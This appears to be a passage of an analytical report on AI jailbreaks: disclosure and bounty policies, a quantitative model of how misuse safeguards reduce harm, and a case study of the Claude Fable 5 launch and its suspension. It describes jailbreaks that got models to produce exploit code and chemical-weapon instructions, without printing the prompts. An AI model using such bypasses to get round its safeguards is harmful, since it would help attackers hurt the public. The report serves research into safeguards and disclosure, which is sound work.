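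This argument is weaker if the best attackers avoid bounties, and experts outside Anthropic's programme found universal jailbreaks that its participants had missed. Attackers may also earn more by selling a jailbreak than by reporting it. Selling one to ten people for $5,000 each would earn $50,000, while Anthropic's bounty paid at most $26,000 in May 2025. Anthropic's report gives no actual black-market prices.

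### The dispute over disclosure

Reporting is the safest of the four choices, but people who find jailbreaks may have nowhere to report them. A 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed only Anthropic as paying for universal jailbreaks, with prizes of up to $25,000. Google and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their bounties.

The choice had widened only a little by August 2026, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work on testing AI models, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to either company, researchers had to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. The companies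 graded the reports themselves, using criteria that researchers couldn't see. Barton-Cooper also describes sending xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and getting only an automated response.

The companies' stated positions differ:

| Company | Position |
|---|---|
| Google | Fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so users should report them through the product |
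| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Its bounty excludes problems with the model's behaviour, which people should report by email |
| OpenAI | Its bounty's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Anthropic | Participants in its weapons bounty need permission to disclose even jailbreaks that it has fixed, but anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without a confidentiality agreement |

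Barton-Cooper and Gleave reject Google's argument because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The studies by Peng and Ming support their view for many attacks, though Anthropic's estimate that fixing fundamental weaknesses takes weeks to months partly supports Google. But slow fixes don't justify refusing reports, since a provider that knows about a jailbreak can at least watch for people using it. Google's feedback buttons are a poor substitute because they let users flag a harmful answer but not explain the method that produced it.

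Confidentiality has a stronger justification, because if a finder publishes a working method before the patch, every reader can use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but they object to agreements that never expire and to unclear rules about whether a researcher may warn other companies. The second objection matters a lot in this model, because a jailbreak that works on several companies' AI systems may keep working on the others long after the first company patches it.

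Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks addresses several of these objections. Researchers can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, so the channel does little to compete with a private buyer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar channels for other dangerous subjects, and suspect that Anthropic opened this one because of government pressure over Fable 5.

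They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, warn every affected company at once, pay finders and let them publish after a limited delay. Computer security has had a similar body since 1988, and in July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to that body. Companies can still choose whether to take part. A clearinghouse would also hold many unpatched jailbreaks, so a leak from it could do far more damage than a leak from one company.

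## Turning breaches into expected harm

A jailbreak adds harm only if someone uses it in a project that succeeds and would otherwise have failed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how to estimate this added harm, or uplift. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one is for a hypothetical provider and covers novices who attempt something that could cause large-scale harm. It defines novices as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

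In this model, safeguards reduce harm by using up attackers' time. An attacker willing to spend three months on a project gets less done if they spend half of that time getting past the safeguards.

### The four equations

An attempt is a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks. The model has seven inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Experts on the threat |
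| D | Expected damage per success | Experts on the threat |
| f_T(t) | How the time people are willing to spend varies | Experts on the threat |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds without the AI model | Experts on the threat |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the AI model unguarded | Experts, using tests of the model's dangerous capabilities |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per day to the unguarded model | Experts, using the same tests |
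| E(r) | Extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | Red-team tests |

Uplift is the annual risk with the protected model minus the annual risk without it:

(1) U = R_post − R_none

(2) R_none = aD ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

(3) R_post = aD ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

(4) p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The integrals average the chance of success over the different lengths of time that people keep trying. Multiplying by a gives the expected number of successes per year, and multiplying that by D gives the expected damage.

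Clymer and colleagues print p_pre instead of p_none in equation 2. This looks like a misprint, because they define p_none as the chance of success without an AI assistant. As printed, the equation would compare the model with safeguards to the model without them, so uplift would be negative whenever the safeguards helped at all.

Equation 4 shifts the unguarded success curve to allow for delay. Suppose a novice makes two requests a day, so 30 requests take 15 days with an unguarded model. If getting them past the safeguards takes another 15 days, a 30-day attempt has the same chance of success as a 15-day attempt with an unguarded model. When the delay is very long, equation 4 can give a lower chance than p_none. The modeller should then use p_none, because an attacker would do better without the AI model.

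To measure E(r), testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the provider records how long each tester takes. Bans would interrupt the testing, so instead of banning testers, the provider adds time to their scores. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Testers may start with the easiest requests, which real attackers often can't do, so this part of the estimate probably overstates the risk.

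### A worked example

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year. The numbers in this example are invented, and the safeguards double the time that everything takes.

| Length of attempt | Attempts per year | Chance without the model | Chance with it unguarded | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 70 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Three months | 25 | 0.5% | 4% | 1.5% |
| Twelve months | 5 | 5% | 15% | 8% |
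| Expected successes per year | | 0.445 | 2.45 | 1.055 |

The unguarded model adds 2.005 expected successes a year (2.45 − 0.445), and the protected one adds 0.61 (1.055 − 0.445). The safeguards therefore remove about 70% of the uplift. If each success causes $1 billion of damage, the remaining uplift adds $610 million of expected damage a year.

The 70% reduction doesn't depend on the number of attempts or the damage per success, since both multiply every term. It also varies little with how long people persist. The safeguards remove 67% of the uplift for one-month attempts, 71% for three-month attempts and 70% for twelve-month attempts. But a provider that has to keep risk below a fixed threshold needs the absolute figure, which depends on all of these inputs.

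### How long people keep trying

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how long attackers persist. It combines case studies of terrorist plots, data on how attackers prepared, and a survey of experts and skilled forecasters. Roughly half of those still trying give up with each doubling of the time spent. So among people willing to spend at least one month, about 1/t are willing to spend at least t months.

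| Time spent | Righetti's estimate (90% interval) | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 months | 32% (20% to 60%) | 30% |
| At least 6 months | 16% (7% to 40%) | 5% |
| At least 12 months | 8% (2% to 30%) | 5% |
| At least 24 months | 4% (1% to 20%) | 0% |

The example is close to these estimates at three months but has fewer very persistent people. The protected model's uplift falls from 0.61 to 0.48 successes a year if we use the low ends of the intervals for three and twelve months, and rises to 1.32 if we use the high ends. Direct data are scarce, and Righetti also checks the curve against dieting, New Year's resolutions and gym membership. These comparisons can show only that the general shape is plausible.

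Without AI, the few people who persist account for most expected successes. In the example, the five longest attempts account for 56% without the model but only 31% with the unguarded model. Righetti similarly finds that novices' current chances of success are concentrated among people who persist for six months or more. To add much risk, AI would probably have to help the much larger number of people who stop sooner.

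### A delay once or a delay every time

The assumption that every request takes twice as long is a strong one, because someone who finds a universal jailbreak does most of the work once and can then ask freely until a patch closes it. The few participants who succeeded in Anthropic's public demonstration needed about 50 hours on average, or a little over a week of full-time work.

The next table applies different delays to the worked example, with straight lines between the known points on the unguarded success curve.

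| Delay from the safeguards | Expected successes per year | Uplift removed |
|---|---|---|
| Every request takes twice as long | 1.055 | 70% |
| Half a month, once | 1.79 | 33% |
| 50 hours, once | 2.07 | 19% |
| 50 hours every month, because patches force a new search | 1.64 | 40% |

A half-month delay has the same effect on a one-month attempt whether it happens once or keeps recurring, but a single delay barely affects a year-long project. Patches and bans therefore matter partly because they make attackers lose that time again. A provider that reports only the time to the first jailbreak doesn't give readers enough information to choose between these rows.

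### When a universal jailbreak suddenly appears

Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens if the safeguards fail after release. Attempts start at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak makes the protected model as useful to attackers as the unguarded one. People partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at a faster rate. The annualised risk then climbs gradually to a new plateau, because attempts already under way take time to benefit.

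With the paper's example settings, risk crosses the provider's threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The provider acts in time because its policy is to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, by improving the safeguards or restricting access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and say it would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

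The three months also depend on the settings. The table shows results for the same kind of failure in the worked example. Values between the known points again lie on straight lines, and each success is counted when its attempt ends.

| Time since the jailbreak appeared | Expected successes, annualised |
|---|---|
| Just before | 1.06 |
| Half a month | 1.38 |
| One month | 1.71 |
| Three months | 2.19 |
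| Twelve months | 2.45 |

Risk crosses a threshold of two successes a year after just over two months, so a one-month response is fast enough. With a threshold of 1.5, risk crosses it after about three weeks, and the same response is too slow. The extra harm during that first month is still small, about 0.03 expected successes, but people keep the answers they obtained before the patch.

The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people start projects. If news of the jailbreak doubled that number, the annualised figure after one month would be 2.41 instead of 1.71.

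The paper's pseudo-code appears to double-count progress made before the jailbreak. In the worked example, someone three months into an attempt has a 1.5% chance of success, which should rise to 4% after another month and a half of help without safeguards. The pseudo-code adds the two figures to get 5.5%. If the published simulation used this code, it overstated the risk, and the real delay before crossing the threshold was longer than three months.

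### Testing the six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but they argue that a provider can make all of them conservative, so any error would overstate the risk.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale harm takes at least two weeks of work | Some harms are quicker | Too low |
| The number of attempts is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year | A capable model attracts more people, or strong safeguards deter them | Too low or too high |
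| Attempts are independent | Attackers face the same safeguards and share jailbreaks | Average unchanged if damage is proportional to successes, but bad years are hidden |
| The AI model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes | It may also increase the damage or reduce other costs | Usually too low |
| Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards | They can change their plans to avoid the best-protected requests | Too low |
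| Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more | Automated projects may benefit from many more | Too low |

Correlation between attackers' successes does not change the expected number of successes, but a provider that looks only at this average would miss the bad years. For example, an average of 1.055 successes a year could mean 0.9 in nine years out of ten and 2.45 in the tenth, when a universal jailbreak stays open all year.

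Success at the different steps within one attempt can also be correlated. Righetti points out that someone who has managed a difficult technical step is probably more capable or more persistent than average, and so more likely to manage the next one. Multiplying the steps' separate success rates would then underestimate the chance that the whole attempt succeeds.

The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed is harder to defend. In one of Righetti's scenarios, AI doubles the rate at which people with some scientific training try, because they may be more willing if they know their chances have improved. If the protected model in the worked example raised attempts from 100 to 150 a year, uplift would rise from 0.61 to 1.14. Strong safeguards could instead reduce attempts by deterring attackers, as in the contest model, so a provider should estimate a separate value of a for each case.

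*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence against treating time as the only channel. It models nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. Estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time in seven of the nine, and all four factors contributed to the increase. In the worked example, a protected model that also made each success 20% more damaging would give about 35% more uplift, because the extra damage applies to all 1.055 successes.

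Making every input conservative can greatly overstate the risk. If a modeller doubles the best guess for each of these four factors, the estimated risk is 16 times too high. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

### Harms that are quick or need few answers

The model works best for long projects that need many answers. Clymer and colleagues say this kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question.

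The equations leave out a harm that needs only three answers and two days of work, because an attempt is defined as lasting at least two weeks. Even with a shorter minimum, the safeguards could delay only three requests, and a response that takes a month would come too late. For such harms, the chance that a single request gets through is a more useful measure than the average delay, and the provider has to block the answers themselves.

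If there are many routes to a harm, testers can't cover them all with one set of requests. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a task that is especially easy or close to harmless work. If testers can't get help with that task, attackers probably can't get help with harder ones. The provider still needs evidence that the chosen task is among the easiest.

### Attackers who switch to another model

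*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which a refused attacker tries several models until they give up, draw attention from security staff or find a model with weak enough safeguards. The uplift a provider's model adds therefore depends on which other models are available.

Suppose a rival's model gives attackers a 0.3%, 1.2% or 7% chance of success in attempts lasting one, three or twelve months, respectively. With only the rival's model available, attackers would have 0.86 expected successes a year, compared with 0.445 with neither model. The first provider's protected model would add only 0.195 to the 0.86, so even perfect safeguards on it couldn't bring the total below 0.86.

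This choice of baseline can also hide risk. If two companies release identical unguarded models, each can argue that its own model adds no risk because attackers could use the other. Yet together the two models raise expected successes from 0.445 to 2.45. A provider should therefore calculate uplift against both a world with no such AI models and one with the models that already exist.

Open-weight models are the hardest alternative for a provider to affect, because anyone can download and run them, and bans and patches don't reach a downloaded copy. Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, and users can also retrain them to remove refusals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or incentive to do this, but highly motivated attackers remain a concern.

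The largest open-weight models also take expertise to run and adjust, and according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), this concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. That should limit switching by the novices in the uplift model. But one skilled person can remove the safeguards and distribute the modified model to many others. This kind of misuse already happens with image generators. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that modified open-weight models had become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

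For tasks that need the most capable models, open-weight alternatives arrive later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the delay at 6 to 12 months, but says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after nine months and attackers can easily use it, the safeguards in the worked example prevent about one expected success in total, instead of 1.4 every year. The delay may still help if it gives others time to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software.

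An attacker might switch models for only part of a project. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that a weaker model willing to do harmful things can complement a stronger one with safety training. Using each for the parts it will help with could give the attacker a better chance of success than using either alone, so testing each model separately could underestimate the risk.

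### How others have used and criticised uplift models

The UK AI Security Institute, some of whose staff co-wrote the original paper, summarises it in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. The Institute presents the model as one possible approach and expects developers to adapt it. Clymer and colleagues themselves call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally more helpful than having no model.

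Murray and colleagues measure that uncertainty more fully. Following *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), they ask experts for ranges as well as best guesses and combine them by repeated random sampling. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. The number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out when calculating the share of uplift that safeguards remove, which is a reason to trust that share more than the total harm. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Human experts supplied estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, and AI models simulating experts supplied the rest. The simulated experts generally predicted less added risk than the human ones.

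Righetti's results have similarly wide ranges. If AI passed two capability thresholds and nobody added further safeguards, the estimated annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, with a 90% interval from 0.15% to 13%. A company would probably make very different decisions if the chance were 0.15% than if it were 13%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* independently estimates how much protective measures could reduce risk. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a key laboratory task. With protective measures, the estimate fell to 0.4%, removing about 89% of the increase. Besides defences against jailbreaks, those measures included keeping the weights of leading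 models private and requiring suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen orders, so the forecast doesn't show what one provider's safeguards could achieve while attackers can still switch to open-weight models.

Other researchers focus on testing the inputs. Shah and colleagues recommend that red teams start from the key assumptions of a safety case and look for counterexamples. For the uplift model, testers could look for a harmful project that takes less than two weeks. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety research should measure uplift in human studies that compare what participants can do with an AI model and with conventional tools. Such studies could replace some of the expert guesses behind p_none and p_pre, although researchers can't ethically let participants complete a dangerous project.

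Even a good study of people would cover only part of the path to harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. If they are right, a modeller who multiplied the whole success curve by five would greatly overstate the added risk.

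## Checking the model against a launch: Claude Fable 5 in June and July 2026

The launch of Claude Fable 5 tests several steps of the model, because jailbreakers, outside researchers and the US government all put pressure on the same safeguards within four days. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5. Both products use the same AI model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5's safeguards therefore had to keep the public from using hacking skills that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

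### From release to suspension and back

Before the launch, outside bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test.

Soon after the release, a jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator published screenshots and claimed to have got past the safeguards. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already public. It added that getting past the model's own refusals doesn't disable the separate classifiers, which guard against the most dangerous uses.

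Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a method that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

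Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives a timeline of the next day. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At about 5:30 p.m. a letter imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

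Accounts of the hours before the letter differ. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue (*They screwed us*, 2026). According to 张's *Fable 5被封禁前24小时* ("The 24 hours before Fable 5 was blocked"), Amodei asked for more time and information over three calls but never agreed to take the model down, which fits parts of both versions.

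The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

### The safety margin and its cost

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

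| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
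| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

The classifiers block some harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution, and Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer requests in this margin, or sometimes in the ambiguous area beyond it. Narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks get it to answer clearly dangerous requests. Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 as minor.

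To see the effect of the margin, suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score. Harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 3, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| The classifier blocks scores above | Share of harmless requests it blocks | Share of harmful requests it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% |

Lowering the cutoff from 2 to 1 widens the margin, so the classifier misses a seventh as many harmful requests but blocks seven times as many harmless ones. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose a wider margin than for any earlier launch. It made blocking harmless requests less disruptive by passing blocked requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. In the contest model, reducing that disruption justifies a stricter cutoff.

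The margin was widest in biology, where Fable 5 launched with almost all queries blocked. Anthropic explained that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. An August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

A provider could achieve such a cut just by raising the cutoff, but the classifier would then miss many more harmful requests. In the example, reducing wrongly blocked requests from 16% to 2.4% this way would raise the share of missed harmful requests from 2.3% to about 15%. To avoid that, the classifier has to get better at telling harmful and harmless requests apart, with average scores about 4 points apart instead of 3. Anthropic tried to do this by rewriting the classifier's rules in more detail and retraining it. It says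 the new version still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use requests, which is much less precise than its figure for the reduction. Professional biologists gained little, since requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

### Why the parties disagreed about the breach

Anthropic judged Amazon's finding by how much it added to attackers' abilities. In Anthropic's tests, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The uplift over models that attackers could already use was close to zero.

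Officials were more worried about what the find revealed about the safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's argument that the safeguards separate a consumer product from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. He said that Anthropic had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so it was hard to deny that a bypass letting someone operate it was serious. One official described the find as a jailbreak of Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

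The two sides could agree on every fact about the report and still draw different conclusions from it. Suppose an official initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the safeguards are weak throughout, in which case someone would certainly find a minor jailbreak within three days. If there is a 90% chance that someone would find one even with strong safeguards, the discovery should raise the official's estimate only to 11%. If that chance is only 20%, the estimate should rise to 36%. Anthropic had warned at launch that no model was likely to resist every jailbreak, so its view was close to the first case. Officials who expected the safeguards to hold would have been closer to the second.

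They also had different things to lose. Bessent was concerned about attacks on the global financial system, while Anthropic stood to lose customers shortly before a planned stock market listing. In the contest model, a defender chooses stricter safeguards if it would lose more from a breach or if defence costs it less. The government faced the larger loss from a breach and bore little of the cost of defence.

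Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse its decision. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, said they involved defensive work, not mass exploitation. She also argued any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. The extra false alarms after July 1 suggest she was at least partly right about that.

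Anthropic has the better evidence on how severe the find was. It says that US government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also describes the find as routine defensive work, but exploit development is on its own list of high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block. Showing that other models could write this exploit also doesn't show how much further the same method could have gone.

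Officials had a reasonable case for a pause while somebody checked that, but a much weaker one for a 90-minute deadline, since according to Anthropic the letter gave no details of the threat. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a senior official's complaint that Anthropic didn't take the request to fix the problem seriously enough. That complaint is about the company's response, and would apply even if the jailbreak was minor.

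Other concerns may have contributed to the shutdown, so it is also a poor measure of how serious the jailbreak was. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

### A draft scale for severity

Anthropic responded by drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so that companies and governments could describe a cybersecurity jailbreak in the same terms. The scale scores each jailbreak on four axes, which correspond closely to quantities in the earlier models.

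| Axis | What raises the score | Nearest quantity in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The answers take attackers well beyond the tools they already have | Uplift |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or tasks | How close the jailbreak is to universal |
| Ease of weaponization | Someone who knows the technique needs little skill or effort to mount an attack | The cost of reusing a jailbreak |
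| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | The discovery rate and the amount of sharing |

The scores add up to one of five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so adding scores is like multiplying the quantities behind them. If one extra point on any axis meant three times the expected harm, an extra point on each of two axes would mean nine times. The uplift equations also multiply their inputs.

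A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's tests of other models are right, Amazon's finding would probably get that rating. Reviewers can raise a level, for example when a single answer reveals a critical flaw in widely used software or when no quick fix exists, but they can never lower one.

The score also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have scored high, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero now that every scanner detects the flaw.

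This makes sense for judging one jailbreak, but it can hide risk in the same way as measuring uplift only against existing models, because scores fall as more companies release models with the same dangerous skill. A government concerned with total risk would also need to know how that baseline is changing.

The scale might not have prevented the dispute in June. Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about how much the bypass could unlock, so they would also have disagreed about the first two scores. But the scale could have narrowed the argument to a question that testers can answer, if someone other than the company did the grading.

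### Small finds come first

Fable 5's first days fit the expectation that a large group of attackers soon finds a minor jailbreak but takes much longer to find a universal one. If attackers find a minor jailbreak every 100 hours of searching on average and a universal one every 5,000, then after 1,000 hours they have almost certainly found a minor one, but the chance that they have found a universal one is only 18%.

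However, this test is easy to pass, because almost any model in which minor jailbreaks are easier to find would predict the same pattern. To estimate the rates, a modeller would need to know how many people attacked Fable 5 and for how long, and Anthropic hasn't published either figure.

The tests before the launch leave a wide range of possible rates for finding universal jailbreaks. Finding none in 1,000 hours rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 330 hours. At that limit, 1,000 people each searching for ten hours would find about 30. Anthropic says its testers spent thousands of hours on the safeguards in total. If that means 3,000 hours, the limit is one per 1,000 hours, and the same 1,000 people would still find about ten.

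The lack of a known universal jailbreak by June 30 also adds little evidence, because the public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than four days. In Anthropic's 2025 public demonstration, nobody succeeded before the sixth day. The suspension of Fable 5 may have interrupted the most persistent attackers.

Jailbreaks that people find but keep secret make the public record even harder to interpret. If the public spent 10,000 hours attacking Fable 5 and no universal jailbreak became public, that would imply that people find them at a rate below about one per 3,300 hours, assuming every find would have become public. If only a quarter would have, the limit rises to about one per 830 hours. Anthropic said in its reply to Pliny that its review of usage found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get dangerous content. That makes a large number of secret successes less likely,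 but a review can miss the same attacks that the classifiers missed.

The episode doesn't give a good estimate of patching time either. Fable 5 returned with the new classifier about 20 days after Jassy's call, twice the upper end of the one to ten days that Anthropic had expected for many adjustments in 2025. But the company spent much of that time reviewing the evidence with the government, and had less reason to hurry while the model was offline. Amazon's technique was usable for at most four days, because withdrawing the model blocked every jailbreak at once.

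### What a rule of no jailbreaks would require

The government may have demanded more than a fix for the jailbreak Amazon found. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* discusses a reported demand that leading AI models be "unhackable" before companies release them internationally. Sacks described a much narrower request, that Anthropic fix this jailbreak or withdraw the model until it had.

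The two requests differ greatly in difficulty. If 1,000 independent attackers try each month, each one's chance of success must be no more than about 1 in 19,500 to keep the chance that any of them succeeds to 5% a month. To keep it to 5% over a whole year, the limit is about 1 in 234,000. If minor jailbreaks count and each attacker has a 1% chance of finding one, somebody will almost certainly succeed in the first month.

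The contest model gives a defender two options for a single disaster, no defence or full deterrence. If a government forbids any successful attack, only full deterrence remains. But full deterrence doesn't work on people who attack for enjoyment, and jailbreakers who seek an audience are probably among them. The provider could therefore comply with a strict rule only by withdrawing the model.

Anthropic made a similar argument on June 12, warning that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the arithmetic supports the claim if the rule covers minor jailbreaks. A rule that covered only universal jailbreaks would be easier to meet, but with enough attackers and time it could have the same effect.

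The government eventually let Fable 5 return with an imperfect safeguard. If the new classifier misses Amazon's technique 1% of the time and its misses are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer through. Anthropic says such answers wouldn't be detailed enough to help an attacker. In practice, then, officials applied a standard based on how much harm a miss could do, whatever they had demanded in June.

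### After the return

Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it was setting up a team to watch key reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to begin countermeasures immediately after confirming a jailbreak in the most severe class. These changes should reduce how long reported jailbreaks keep working, but they have little effect on those that finders keep secret.

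Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in their July tests, but it would not be surprising if someone found one later, because the UK AI Security Institute has found one for every system it has tested.

Anthropic also promised US government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards, but British testers may have to wait longer. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had taken steps to secure US systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). If a provider loses 1,000 of 3,000 hours of pre-launch testing and testers find no universal jailbreak in the remaining hours, the highest discovery rate it can't rule out rises from one per 1,000 hours to one per 670. The loss could matter more than this increase suggests,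 because the institute's specialists have found jailbreaks where many other testers have not.
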